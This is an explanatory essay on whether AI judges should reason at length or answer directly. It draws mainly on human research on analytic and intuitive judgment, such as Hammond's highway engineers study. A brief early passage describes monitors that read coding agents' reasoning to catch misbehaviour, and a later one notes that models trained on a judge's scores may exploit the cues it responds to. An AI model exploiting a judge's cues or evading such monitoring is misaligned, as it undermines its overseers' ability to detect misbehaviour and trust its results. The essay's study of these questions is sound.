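# Analytic and Intuitive Judgment in AI Oversight: Does the Right Mode Depend on the Task?

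## Two modes of judging and the question for AI oversight

Psychologists distinguish two modes of judgment. In the analytic mode, people work through steps that they can state, check and repeat. For example, a diner who doubts a restaurant bill adds up the items one by one, and anyone at the table can redo the sum. In the intuitive mode, people judge by overall impression, without steps they could state. Someone who answers the phone and hears at once that a friend is upset usually cannot explain how they could tell from the voice.

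The definitions of analytic and intuitive judgment go back to the psychologist Kenneth Hammond. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, quotes his account of analysis as a "step-by-step, conscious, logically defensible process". Intuition is whatever produces an answer without such a process, so the term covers both an expert's trained eye and a wild guess. Many tasks allow both modes. Mosier gives the example of a pilot deciding where to start the descent for landing. A novice combines computations with cues outside the aircraft, while an experienced pilot looks out of the window and recognises that the situation looks right. Hammond put the two modes at the ends of a continuum and called the mixtures between them quasirational.

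According to a line of research that began with Hammond, analytic and intuitive judgment each work better on certain kinds of task. This idea now applies to AI oversight, where AI systems grade the work of other AI systems and designers must decide whether the grader should reason at length or answer at once.

### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that scores, ranks or accepts the output of an AI system. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents such a judge as ŷ = J(x, C). The judge J receives the item to assess, x, and a context C, which may hold a scoring guide, a reference answer or worked examples. It returns a verdict ŷ, which is a grade for one answer, a choice between two, or a written critique. Developers turned to such judges because human graders are slow and expensive and often disagree, and because older automatic measures, which compare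 an output with a reference text, work poorly on open-ended writing.

The judge's score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn high scores, so any systematic error in the judge's scoring also shapes what the model learns. Judges also rank competing models and filter machine-written training data. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that they can also pick the best of several candidate answers while a system is in use.

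Monitoring is the use closest to oversight in the ordinary sense. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI has a reasoning model read its coding agents' sessions after they end, including their tool use and internal reasoning, and send suspicious cases to human reviewers. The monitor reads the agents' reasoning because, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone. Having a monitor read another model's reasoning is a separate choice from having it reason before giving its verdict.

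That choice separates a reasoning judge from a direct judge. A reasoning judge writes out an analysis of the item before giving its verdict, while a direct judge gives the verdict at once. The analysis influences the verdict because a language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what it has already written. Often the two judges are the same model in different settings. The benchmark *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges of mixed text and images, includes a model family, InternVL3.5, in which an instruction switches the reasoning on or off while the model's weights (its learned parameters) stay the same. Another family, Qwen3-VL, comes as two separate variants, one developed specifically for reasoning, so a gap between their results may reflect training as well as mode. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) likewise compares "thinking" and "non-thinking"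 variants on accuracy, amount of computation and resistance to bias.

Longer reasoning does not give a judge more evidence. A judge that sees only the text of a program can reason for pages without establishing whether the program runs. You et al. survey a newer class of judges that gather evidence by running code, opening files or looking up sources. The choice between analytic and intuitive modes concerns how a judge uses the evidence it has.

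### Three claims about modes and tasks

People discussing which mode suits which task tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. The inducement claim is that properties of a task, such as the number of cues or how a display presents them, lead people to use a certain mode. Researchers can test this without knowing the right answers, because it concerns only how people judge. The claim that one mode is more accurate than the other requires a standard of correctness but can be tested on a single kind of task. The matching claim is that the more accurate mode changes with the task, so testing it requires both modes, at least two kinds of task and a standard of correctness for each.

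Inducement and matching are easy to confuse. Mosier writes that characteristics of the task and of the decision maker influence the choice of tactic and its probable success. The influence on choice is inducement, and the influence on success is close to matching. Either could hold without the other. For example, a crowded display might lead people to judge by impression on exactly the problems where calculation would serve them better.

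The claim about matching the mode of judgment to the task matters most for designing AI judges, and some invented figures show why. Suppose a judge has equal numbers of calculations to check and letters to assess for tone, and its accuracy could follow either of two patterns.

| Pattern | Task | Analytic mode | Intuitive mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying margin | Checking a calculation | 90% | 60% |
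| Varying margin | Judging the tone of a letter | 75% | 70% |
| Crossover | Checking a calculation | 90% | 60% |
| Crossover | Judging the tone of a letter | 65% | 75% |

Under the varying margin, analysis wins by 30 points on calculations and by 5 on letters. A judge that always reasons scores 82.5% overall. A router, meaning a component that decides which mode will handle each item, cannot improve on this because reasoning is the better mode for every item, and any misclassification lowers accuracy. Under the crossover, constant reasoning scores 77.5%, constant intuition 67.5% and a perfect router 82.5%. Routing can improve accuracy only in this second case, where a perfect router's gain over constant reasoning equals the share of letters times the ten points by which intuition wins on them. If one item in ten is a letter, the gain is one point.

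A statistical test for an interaction does not separate these patterns, because it detects only that the margin between the modes differs across tasks, which is true of both halves of the table. A reader who takes every interaction as support for matching will count the upper half too. The crossover must also lie between kinds of task that a router can recognise in advance. If reasoning fails on scattered items that cannot be identified beforehand, the router cannot tell when to switch modes.

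Developers may sort tasks for efficiency as well as accuracy. Written reasoning takes time and computing power, and a developer might accept the five-point loss on letters to save both. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) recommends selective reasoning under such constraints, though it also describes cases in which reasoning brought in irrelevant considerations and made the verdict worse. *Multi-Crit* found that reasoning helped more on verifiable problems than on open-ended ones, which by itself shows only that the size of the gain varies.

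### What makes a judgment right

Measuring any of these accuracies requires a criterion, an independent standard for scoring judgments as right or wrong. If the same analytic procedure produced the judgments and set the standard, analysis would automatically score higher than intuition.

Hammond and his followers distinguish two kinds of standard for judgments. Correspondence is agreement with the world. For example, a pilot's estimate of the distance to a ridge is good if the ridge is that far away. Coherence is logical consistency, either among the judgments themselves or with rules such as those of probability. A pilot checks for coherence by confirming that the flight mode, settings and displays in the cockpit fit together.

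Coherent beliefs can be badly wrong. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) describes a person who gives a 99% probability to HIV not causing AIDS and 1% to HIV causing it. These beliefs are coherent because the probabilities add up to 100%, but they are disastrously wrong. A similar belief in Thabo Mbeki's South African government delayed treatment and led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who gives 99.9% to HIV causing AIDS and 1% to it not causing AIDS is much nearer the truth, even though those probabilities add up to more than 100% and so break the laws of probability.

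Incoherence can also be fatal. Mosier recounts an Airbus accident near Strasbourg in which the pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. In the active mode, their setting of "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft flew into mountainous terrain miles short of the airport. Mosier argues that checking for consistency is the main route to accuracy in a cockpit full of reliable instruments. This argument depends on the instruments being reliable, because consistency among doubtful inputs is much weaker evidence of accuracy.

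The accuracy of AI judges is hard to measure because open-ended answers often have no criterion beyond human opinion, and people disagree. Feng and colleagues cite agreement rates of only 66% and 63% among the human annotators of two widely used data sets. Their test, SAGE, scores coherence instead and needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six candidate answers each, and the judge compares every pair of answers twice, once in each order. One measure is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. The other is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. Both measures correlated with the models' results on benchmarks with labelled answers (rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.89), so among current judges coherence is a fair sign of accuracy. It does not guarantee accuracy, however, because a judge that always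 preferred the longer answer would score perfectly on both measures.

The criterion can also favour one mode. A judge that always follows the same explicit procedure will give consistent verdicts even when the procedure is wrong, so a coherence criterion tends to make analysis look better than it is. The matching claim is about correctness, and evidence of consistency bears on it only indirectly.

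### Whether there are two modes at all

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011), in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, argue that both kinds of judgment follow rules that lead from cues to a judgment, and that the same rule can serve either kind. They reject the view that the two come from different systems. Their clearest example is the gaze heuristic. A ball player running for a high catch adjusts speed to keep the angle of gaze to the ball constant, without working anything out. Sailors learn the same rule as an explicit instruction to watch the other boat and change course if the angle stays constant, because a constant angle means the boats are on course to collide.

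On this account, accuracy depends on the fit between the rule and the environment, and deliberate judgments are not generally more accurate than intuitive ones. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer cite a comparison across 20 studies in which tallying, which counts the cues in favour, predicted better on average than multiple regression, which estimates a weight for each cue. Because tallying is an explicit procedure that anyone can carry out with pencil and paper, its success is not evidence for intuition. The comparison shows that a simple rule predicted better than a complicated one, but not whether people do better when they spell out their steps.

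Evans and Stanovich (2013), who defend the two-process view in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, agree that both intuition and reflection can be described as following rules, but reply that this cannot settle whether the mechanisms behind them differ. They argue that only reflection needs working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information. The two camps interpret the same experiment differently. Participants had to say whether "some addictive things are not cigarettes" follows from the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises, and 71% accepted it. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer see a conflict between two rules. Evans and Stanovich grant that a conflict alone proves little, but point out that time pressure or a competing memory task makes people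 rely more on belief and less on logic, whereas simply making the task harder should have produced random errors.

They also call it a fallacy that intuition causes all bad thinking and that reflection always leads to the right answer. In their view, intuition does well in a benign environment, which has useful and well-practised cues. It does badly in a hostile environment, such as one where other agents have learned which cues trigger a response and arrange them to their own advantage, as advertisers do. An AI judge whose scores serve as training rewards may face a similar environment, since the training favours whatever cues the judge responds to.

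*On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking* argues that there is currently no good evidence to settle whether thinking involves one process or two, and that the answer would be irrelevant to psychologists anyway. The question about accuracy certainly doesn't depend on it. The commentary *What is intuiting and deliberating?* (2023) discusses the merits of treating intuiting and deliberating as types of behaviour. Defining them by whether the judge can state the steps does this, without assuming a particular mechanism.

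An experiment by Forst and Glöckner (2026), reported in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, shows that the question remains even if the critics are right. The 128 participants made 60 choices between two imaginary stocks after seeing four experts' forecasts and track records. One group was told to decide spontaneously and fast, the other to reflect and take their time. A single computational model, in which pieces of evidence reinforce or inhibit one another until one option prevails, best fit most participants under both instructions, and the mix of strategies did not differ detectably between the groups. Yet the reflective group made the mathematically best choice 91% of the time, averaging 9.2 seconds per choice, while the intuitive group did so 87% of the time, averaging 5.6 seconds. The instruction therefore changed accuracy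 without a detectable change in mechanism. Because the experiment used only one kind of task, it cannot test whether matching the mode to the task helps. It also measured accuracy against a calculation from the stated track records, because the imaginary stocks had no real outcomes.

The objection does affect how to read such comparisons. If accuracy depends on the rule, then one mode may outperform the other because of the rule people happened to follow in it, and a good experiment has to find out which rule that was.

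A direct AI judge resembles an intuitive person in that it gives a verdict without stated steps, but the resemblance is only an analogy. Evans and Stanovich define intuition by its independence from human working memory, which a language model does not have in the same form. The model's direct answer comes from a large computation, shaped by training on text that includes a great deal of other people's explicit reasoning. A reasoning judge is also an imperfect analogue of a person reasoning analytically, because its written steps may not be the ones that produced its verdict. Findings about people can therefore suggest what to look for in AI judges, but only experiments on AI judges can establish it.

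## Cognitive continuum theory and the highway engineers experiment

The matching claim comes mainly from Hammond, who built it into cognitive continuum theory. The theory places modes of judgment on one continuum, from intuition to analysis, and tasks on another, from those that induce intuition to those that induce analysis. Hammond predicted that people judge most accurately when their position on the first continuum matches the task's position on the second. He and three colleagues tested this on 21 highway engineers in Colorado. The results support the inducement claim fairly well but the matching claim much more weakly, and on one of the three tasks most engineers' results were the opposite of what Hammond predicted.

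### Properties of modes and tasks

*The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition* (Hammond, Hamm and colleagues, 1984) criticises defining intuition only as the absence of analysis and lists six properties that separate the two modes. An intuitive judge works fast, with little awareness of the process, and combines the cues in something like a weighted average. The weights drift, so the judge may decide the same case differently the next day. An analytic judge works slowly, consciously and consistently, using rules specific to the task. Intuitive judges trust their answers more than their method, while the reverse is true of analytic judges.

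The two modes should also produce different errors. Intuitive errors should follow a normal distribution, with many small misses and few large ones. Analytic judgments should mostly be right or nearly right, with an occasional very large error. For example, a diner who guesses the total of a restaurant bill will usually be off by a little, while one who adds it up will get it exactly right unless they misplace a decimal point and get a total ten times too high.

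These are the main task properties that, according to Hammond and colleagues, draw a judge towards one mode or the other:

| Property of the task | Tends to induce intuition | Tends to induce analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cues | More than five | Few |
| Display of cues | All at once | One after another |
| Measurement of cues | By the senses, unreliable | By instrument, reliable |
| Redundancy among cues | High | Low |
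| Division into smaller steps | Left to the judge | Supplied with the task |
| Rule for combining cues | None available | Available |
| Form of the best rule | A sum with similar weights | Nonlinear, with unequal weights |
| Certainty of the right answer, given the cues | Low | High |

When a task shows many overlapping cues at once, and the judge must size them up by eye without knowing a rule for combining them, the judge will take in many cues roughly, read each a little differently every time, and merge them into a kind of average. Someone who averages cues with the wrong weights still ends up near the best answer, particularly when the cues overlap. Hammond and colleagues suggest that this tolerance for error would have given an evolutionary advantage to any organism able to use several cues, especially when time was short.

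Hammond (1988), in *Judgement and Decision Making in Dynamic Tasks*, wrote that tasks "induce, but do not compel" a mode of judgment. The word "induce" deliberately leaves room for exceptions, since people can make hasty guesses from a column of numbers or analyse a picture endlessly. People also switch modes when the one they are using fails. They start to reason a problem out when quick judgments keep turning out wrong, and they start to guess when reasoning gets nowhere. A change in the task can have the same effect. For example, an operator who has been reading instruments in sequence, with time to anticipate each value, may suddenly have to take in unexpected readings from several at once. Hammond predicted that such an operator would shift towards intuition and might be unable to explain the resulting action afterwards.

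Hammond called the matching claim the "correspondence-accuracy principle". Few people doubt its first part, that analysis suits a task laid out for analysis. Its second part is that on a task laid out for intuition, someone who judges by impression will be more accurate than someone who analyses. A crossover depends on this second part, which Hammond grants "defies common sense" and contradicts most of the research of the time.

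### Surface and depth

The depth of a task is how its cues actually relate to the right answer, and its surface is how a display presents those cues. A logic problem is analytic in depth, but a teacher can present it in logical symbols, in ordinary language, as a diagram or as a picture, and each of these surfaces encourages less analysis than the one before. Surface and depth are congruent when they are at the same point on the task continuum. Hammond complained that engineers design the depth of a control system carefully, because the system has to work, but then choose its displays almost arbitrarily.

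The highway experiment tested two predictions about accuracy that follow from this distinction and are easily confused. The first is that people judge better when the surface of a task is congruent with its depth. The second is that people judge better when their mode of judgment corresponds to the task. The first can guide whoever designs the display, and the second can guide the person making the judgment.

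### Twenty-one engineers and forty roads

Most research of the period compared people's intuitive judgments with a formal model's answers, such as those given by the laws of probability. Hammond (1986), in *A Theoretically Based Review of Theory and Research*, objected that researchers were judging intuition by its logical coherence, although its defenders claim only that it gets the facts right. The model also set the standard, and unlike human analysis, it had exactly the right information and made no errors. The highway experiment therefore compared each engineer's intuition with the same engineer's analysis, and scored both against a separate criterion.

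The engineers were men aged 30 to 70, and each gave about 20 hours. They judged stretches of 40 two-lane rural highways on three questions, which Hammond and colleagues chose to represent different depths:

- **Aesthetics** (intuitive): how attractive is the road? The criterion was the consensus of 91 citizens who had viewed film strips, slides or photocopied frames of the same roads.
- **Safety** (quasirational): how high is its accident rate? The criterion was the recorded rate over seven years.
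- **Capacity** (analytic): how many vehicles can it carry in an hour? The criterion came from calculations in the *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard handbook of the profession.

Each question came with three surfaces. For the intuitive surface, the engineers watched a film strip of about 100 frames taken along the road. For the quasirational surface, they saw a bar graph of eight to ten features, such as lane width and curves per mile. For the analytic surface, they received only the names of these features, with paper, pencils and a calculator, and had to write a formula that applied to any two-lane rural highway. They averaged 64 seconds per film strip and 19 per bar graph. Most spent most of an hour writing a formula, while three who received detailed guidance averaged 2 hours and 40 minutes.

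Hammond and colleagues placed the nine combinations on the task continuum by measuring eight task properties, including the number of cues, their redundancy and the availability of a rule, and adding up the scores. A higher total means that the task induces more analysis.

| Task | Film strip | Bar graph | Own formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | 1.84 | 3.53 | 4.09 |
| Safety | 5.38 | 6.90 | 7.47 |
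| Capacity | 6.96 | 8.56 | 9.13 |

The index weights every property equally because nobody knew their relative power, and some of the results are odd. Writing a formula for the beauty of a road ranks as a more intuitive task than judging its safety from film. Bar graphs and formulas also score close together, although reading a chart for 19 seconds and constructing an equation are very different activities.

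A second index measured the engineer's mode from four signs of analysis. The first was consistency, assessed for film strips and bar graphs by how well a fixed weighting of the cues reproduced his judgments, and for formulas by how closely the formula he handed in matched the one he intended. The other signs were a rule more complicated than a weighted sum, a sharply peaked distribution of errors with some extreme values, and more confidence in the method than in the answers. Hammond and colleagues rescaled each measure within each engineer and again added them with equal weights. A high score therefore means that an engineer was more analytic than in his other conditions, not more analytic than other engineers.

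### How far the task set the mode

Across the nine conditions, the two indices correlated positively for 19 of the 21 engineers, and the mean correlation was .506. Only nine of the individual correlations were statistically significant, but each was based on just nine data points, so the consistency across engineers is better evidence than the individual significance tests.

In a regression that included both surface and depth, the mean coefficient, which gives the shift in the mode index per point on the task index, was .599 for surface and .244 for depth. Hammond and colleagues concluded that surface may have the stronger influence. Moving from film strip to formula raises the task index by only about 2.2 points on average, while moving from aesthetics to capacity raises it by about 5.1. The change of display therefore shifted the mode index by about 1.3 and the change of task by about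 1.2, so their total effects were nearly equal. The display had a larger effect per point, but that comparison depends on whether the equally weighted index measures points of surface and depth on the same scale.

The display also partly forced the engineers' mode of judgment. An engineer told to write a formula cannot answer by impression, so the experiment provides little evidence about which mode people choose for themselves based on how a task looks.

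The engineers' thinking was only partly analytic even when they wrote formulas. Hamm (1985), in *Moment by Moment Variation in the Cognitive Activity of Experts*, analysed what six of them said while thinking aloud over their formulas, and found that they used different modes for different parts of the job. As the theory predicted, their statements were on average more analytic for capacity than for aesthetics, and they alternated between modes faster for capacity, where the professional standards are higher. A label such as "the analytic condition" therefore describes the balance of an engineer's thinking over the whole task.

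### Which displays gave the best judgments

Hammond and colleagues scored accuracy as the correlation between an engineer's judgments of the roads and the criterion. An engineer scored well by putting the roads in the right order and in roughly the right proportions. The overall level didn't affect the score, so an engineer who overestimated every accident rate by the same amount would still score perfectly.

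Eleven of 20 engineers judged capacity more accurately with the film strip or the bar graph than with their own formula. Eleven of 21 did so for safety, but only 3 did for aesthetics, where the other 18 were most accurate with a formula. Hammond and colleagues conclude that other modes of judgment can be more accurate than analysis as people actually practise it. These 25 cases support that conclusion.

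However, these figures do not show that intuition was generally as good. Each is the share of engineers who did better with at least one of the two other displays than with the formula. If all three displays had been equally good, that share would have been about two thirds. It was 55% for capacity, 52% for safety and 14% for aesthetics. In so small a group, the gap between the first two shares and two thirds could be chance, but all three are below two thirds, so none is evidence that impressions work better than formulas.

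The order of the three shares is a bigger problem for the matching claim. If the claim were right, formulas would have lost most often on aesthetics and least often on capacity, but the reverse happened. When Hammond and colleagues tested the predicted ranking of displays within each task, they found it on capacity, no significant pattern on safety, and the opposite ranking on aesthetics. They write that the results "clearly disconfirm" the hypothesis that accuracy is best when surface and depth are congruent. The results fit the rival hypothesis, that the formula is best on every task, better. In the terms used for the invented figures on calculations and letters, the engineers' results look more like a varying margin than a crossover, and the formula's margin was clearest on aesthetics, where intuition should have won.

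### Two slips

Some of the engineers' formulas failed badly. On the safety task, one engineer started with a weight of .10 for all ten features, then raised the important ones to .12 and meant to lower the minor ones to .08. He wrote .8 instead, so the features he considered least important dominated the result. His formula correlated only .071 with the accident rates. He had meant its answers to fall between 0 and 32, but they missed by an average of 44.2.

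On the capacity task, another engineer meant to subtract a set of factors from a maximum of 2,500 vehicles but added an extra minus sign. His answers correlated −.574 with the criterion, so he tended to rate roads with more capacity lower. After Hammond and colleagues corrected this and a smaller mistake, the correlation rose to .879, and he went from the least accurate engineer to the most accurate.

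Eight aesthetics formulas, seven safety formulas and nine capacity formulas contained such errors. The errors hardly affected the answers for aesthetics but had much larger effects for safety and capacity. The median correlation between answers from the faulty and corrected formulas was .997 for aesthetics, .715 for safety and .668 for capacity. The features of an attractive road overlap, so when a formula gets one wrong, the others still provide the same information. A capacity calculation has less of this protection against errors.

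The slips fit the predicted pattern of few but large errors, except that the large errors all come from the same engineer. Someone who works out each case separately may make one large error among many correct answers, but someone who writes a rule repeats its flaw in every case. Hammond and colleagues link this fragility to the ideas of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, which Hammond developed. Brunswik thought that perception was stupid but safe, and that a malfunctioning intellect was more dangerous.

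Slips do not fully explain why engineers sometimes did worse with formulas than with other displays. When Hammond and colleagues used a statistical measure that removes the effects of slips and inconsistency, 12 of 20 engineers still scored higher with another display than with the formula on capacity, as did 12 of 21 on safety.

### Why formulas won on aesthetics

The engineers had never tried to calculate the beauty of a road and could think of nothing better than to "add up the factors". Fifteen of the 21 wrote purely additive formulas for aesthetics, compared with four for safety and four for capacity. Hammond and colleagues attribute the aesthetics result to this lucky choice. A weighted sum of the eight aesthetic features accounted for 94% of the variation in the citizens' consensus. Because the features overlapped heavily, with an average correlation of .56, even badly chosen weights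 gave nearly the right answers.

On this account, the engineers' formulas stated openly the same rule that the citizens, and the engineers themselves, followed when they simply looked at a road. The advantage of the formula lay in its consistency. Hammond's group analysed accuracy with an equation from the lens model, Brunswik's account of how people infer something hidden from visible cues. When a weighted sum describes both the task and the judge well, the equation reduces to

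accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Here G is the judge's knowledge, the accuracy that remains after removing inconsistency and the unpredictability of the task. Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the criterion, and Rₛ measures how well such a sum predicts the judge's answers, which indicates consistency. Rₑ was about .97 for aesthetics. If an engineer with a G of .95 judges by eye with a consistency of .80, his accuracy is .95 × .97 × .80, or about .74. If he writes the same knowledge into a formula, his consistency rises to 1 and his accuracy to about .92.

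The data fit this account. When Hammond and colleagues compared G alone, 14 of the 21 engineers scored higher with another display than with the formula, the two thirds expected by chance. The engineers knew about as much with one display as with another, and the formula let them apply their knowledge consistently.

The explanation is a weak defense of the matching claim, though. Consistency is one of the properties by which Hammond distinguishes analysis from intuition, so an engineer who becomes more accurate through consistency does so through analysis. The comparison is especially informative because the rule was roughly the same in both modes. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argue that accuracy depends on the rule, which leaves open whether stating the rule also helps, and here it did.

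The result also does not look like an accident of one task. In Hammond's theory, additive rules and redundant cues are typical of tasks that induce intuition. They make a written sum accurate for the same reason they make a rough mental average accurate. Intuition could still be more accurate than analysis on such a task if the analyst overlooked important cues, measured them badly or chose a poor rule. Hammond and colleagues expected such errors, but they prevented many of them by choosing the cues and supplying the measurements themselves.

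Those measurements gave the formulas some advantage unrelated to mode. The aesthetic ratings were averages from 14 of the same citizens whose consensus formed the criterion, whereas an engineer watching a film strip had to rely on what he saw and his own taste. But the bar graphs showed the same ratings, and the formulas also outperformed the judgments engineers made from the bar graphs, so better information cannot be the whole explanation.

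### The evidence for correspondence

The best evidence for the matching claim comes from pooling all nine conditions. For each engineer, Hammond and colleagues correlated accuracy with the gap between the task index and the mode index across the conditions. The mean correlation was about −.37, so the engineers tended to be less accurate when their mode matched the task less closely. A correlation of this size accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation in accuracy.

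Pooling also mixes differences between modes with differences between tasks, since some criteria are easier to predict than others. Hammond and colleagues therefore also ranked the displays within each task by how analytically each engineer had actually judged them. On capacity, 17 of the 20 engineers matched the predicted order exactly or with one deviation. On safety, no more engineers matched it than would be expected by chance, and on aesthetics the order again went against the prediction. The capacity result cannot show whether the best mode depends on the task, because someone who thinks analysis is always best would predict the same order.

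Part of the link may also come from how the two measures are calculated. Consistency is one of the four components of the mode index and one of the three factors in accuracy, so an engineer who becomes more consistent scores higher on both, whether or not matching helps.

For congruence, the problem is the sign of the correlation. Hammond and colleagues gave a condition 2 points if surface and depth were congruent, 1 if they were a step apart and 0 if they were at opposite ends. If congruence helped, the correlation between points and accuracy should have been positive. In the 1984 report, the mean correlation is −.179, significantly different from zero. Hammond and colleagues interpreted this as slight support for congruence, but as printed, it is evidence against it.

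The minus sign could be a misprint, but it fits the other findings. For example, writing a formula for aesthetics scores 0 for congruence but gave excellent results. Even if the sign is wrong, the relation would explain only about 3% of the variation, and the comparisons within tasks would still contradict it. The abstract of the journal version, *Direct comparison of the efficacy of intuitive and analytical cognition* (Hammond, Hamm and colleagues, 1987), does not settle the sign, because it mentions the correspondence between task and mode but makes no claim about congruence.

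Hammond's descriptions of the correspondence result grew firmer over time. The 1984 text describes the relation as weak, and its abstract says accuracy was related "in part" to correspondence. The 1987 abstract leaves out the qualification. In 1988 Hammond wrote that correspondence "did lead to greater judgmental accuracy across nine conditions", but added that the question needed far more research.

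### Limits of the design

All the engineers worked in the same order, from film strips to bar graphs to formulas, with at least a week between them. Hammond and colleagues chose this order because earlier research had found that explicit analysis of cues changes later intuitive judgments, while intuitive judgment does not change later analysis. But by the time the engineers wrote their formulas, they had already judged all 40 roads twice on the same question, so any benefit from practice would have favored the formulas. This strengthens the evidence for intuition in the cases where impressions did better, and somewhat weakens the evidence for analysis from the formulas' success on aesthetics.

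The displays differed in more than the mode of judgment they were meant to induce. When judging safety and capacity, the engineers used an abstract scale from 1 to 10 for the film strips but real units, such as vehicles per hour, for the bar graphs and formulas. The film strips also contained different information from the list of measured features.

The sample was small, with twenty-one experts from one profession, although each made many judgments. The number of tasks is a more serious limit, because the matching claim is about kinds of task and the experiment had only one example of each kind. The aesthetics task differed from the capacity task in the number and redundancy of its cues, its familiarity to the engineers, and the source of its criterion, so the results cannot show which difference mattered.

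The capacity criterion is also at odds with Hammond's own argument for direct comparison, because it was itself an analytic model, the average of two handbook calculations. The handbook rests on extensive research into real traffic, so the criterion was not arbitrary. But the predicted order appeared only for capacity, the one task where a formula defined the right answer. The safety task came closest to testing judgments against real outcomes, because it used recorded accidents, and there the engineers' results did not clearly support either side.

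### Other tests of the theory

Hamm summarises a series of computer experiments in which the psychologist William Howell and his colleagues varied 14 task features separately. The features usually affected judgment as Hammond had predicted. One exception was time pressure, which made judgment more intuitive when people had to combine information or decide when to stop collecting it, but not in more complicated tasks, such as allocating resources in an emergency. One explanation is that a complicated task consists of several subtasks, each prompting its own mix of intuition and analysis, so a single position on the continuum describes it poorly.

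A test of the task index counted against the theory. In the first of two experiments in *Metacognition and Decision Making*, Schaefer (2003) had 60 students learn to assess the threat from an approaching aircraft. For some students, threat rose steadily with the cues, while for others it followed an inverted U, highest at middling values. Nonlinear relations count as inducing analysis, so the inverted-U versions scored far higher on the index. From this, Schaefer derived the prediction that students would perform better on those versions and have more insight into their own judgments.

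The students did much worse on the curved versions and had less insight. On the straight-line versions, they showed more of the confidence pattern that Hammond associates with analysis, trusting their method more than their answers. A second experiment, with a falling straight line and an upright U, again found better performance on the straight line. Schaefer suggests that the shape of the relation may matter more than an equally weighted index allows. His software did not let him vary how predictable the threat was, so he left out one of the properties that Hammond considered important. The experiments compared easy with hard relations, without having people judge the same relation in both modes. They are therefore evidence against the index as a way of sorting tasks, but weaker evidence about whether matching mode to task improves accuracy.

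*Cognitive adaptation and its consequences* (Dunwoody, 2000) tested matching more directly, also with a threat assessment task. The experiment varied the task's surface by showing information as icons or numbers, and its depth by changing its structure. As the theory predicted, icons led to more intuitive judgment than numbers. The task's structure also affected participants' mode of judgment, but not in the way the theory predicted. Dunwoody attributes this to the task's complexity and to participants settling for good-enough answers. Analysis produced a more sharply peaked distribution of errors than intuition, as Hammond expected.

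Accuracy depended on how analytic the participants were, not on whether their mode of thinking matched the task. Dunwoody thinks this was probably because the task manipulations were quantitative, which would mean that calculation helped even on the supposedly intuitive versions. This may be right, but the experiment still doesn't support the matching claim. A fair test would need at least one task on which there is independent reason to expect intuition to be more accurate.

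## Experiments that make people give reasons or stop them deliberating

Psychologists have proposed that intuition might be more accurate than analysis on two kinds of task: judging things that are hard to put into words, such as tastes and faces, and choosing between options with more features than anyone can keep in mind. Experimenters tested the first by making some people explain themselves before judging, and the second by giving some people a puzzle to stop them deliberating. Later studies partly replicated the finding that explaining makes judgments worse, but not the finding that distraction makes choices better.

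### Reasons for liking a jam

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' ratings of five strawberry jams with experts' ratings. After tasting the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The others wrote about their choice of university subject. Then everyone rated the jams.

The expert ratings came from the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Seven trained tasters had scored 45 jams on 16 characteristics, such as sweetness and aroma, according to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's teaching protocol, *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*. Wilson and Schooler bought the jams ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th.

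Students who had written about their studies agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of .55. Among students who had given reasons, the average was .11, not reliably different from zero. These figures come from the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a sceptical book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks.

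A correlation over five jams is noisy. If students ranked the jams at random, their individual correlations would vary around zero with a standard deviation of .5. Averaging within each group of about 25 students removes most of this noise, so a gap of .44 between the two groups is about three standard errors. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, although the sample was small.

Wilson and Schooler found a similar result when 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, while evaluating every attribute can make people's judgments more moderate, so that the options seem more alike.

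The criterion is questionable because the students were rating their own liking, and it is not a mistake to enjoy the jam ranked 44th. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a change of attitude does not show that reflection did harm, and that the new attitude might be better informed. However, they assume that people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences. Predictions of behaviour have a firmer criterion, because they can be checked against what people go on to do. Wilson and LaFleur found that people who analysed their reasons for acting in a certain way predicted their own behaviour less accurately and with more confidence (reported in Sieck, Quinn and Schooler, 1999, *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*).

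The experts scored each jam on 16 separate characteristics, which is an analytic procedure. The experiment therefore shows that untrained people analysed jam badly, not that jam is unsuited to analysis. Mind Hacks' *when giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013) adds that giving reasons does not distort experts' feelings in the same way, because their intuitions and explicit reasoning agree.

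The students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had written, and Newell and Shanks also suggest this may be because the students felt they ought to be consistent. The procedure made this pressure fairly weak, since the students put their lists in the bin and gave anonymous ratings to a second experimenter, who did not know which group they were in. But they may still have wanted to seem consistent to themselves.

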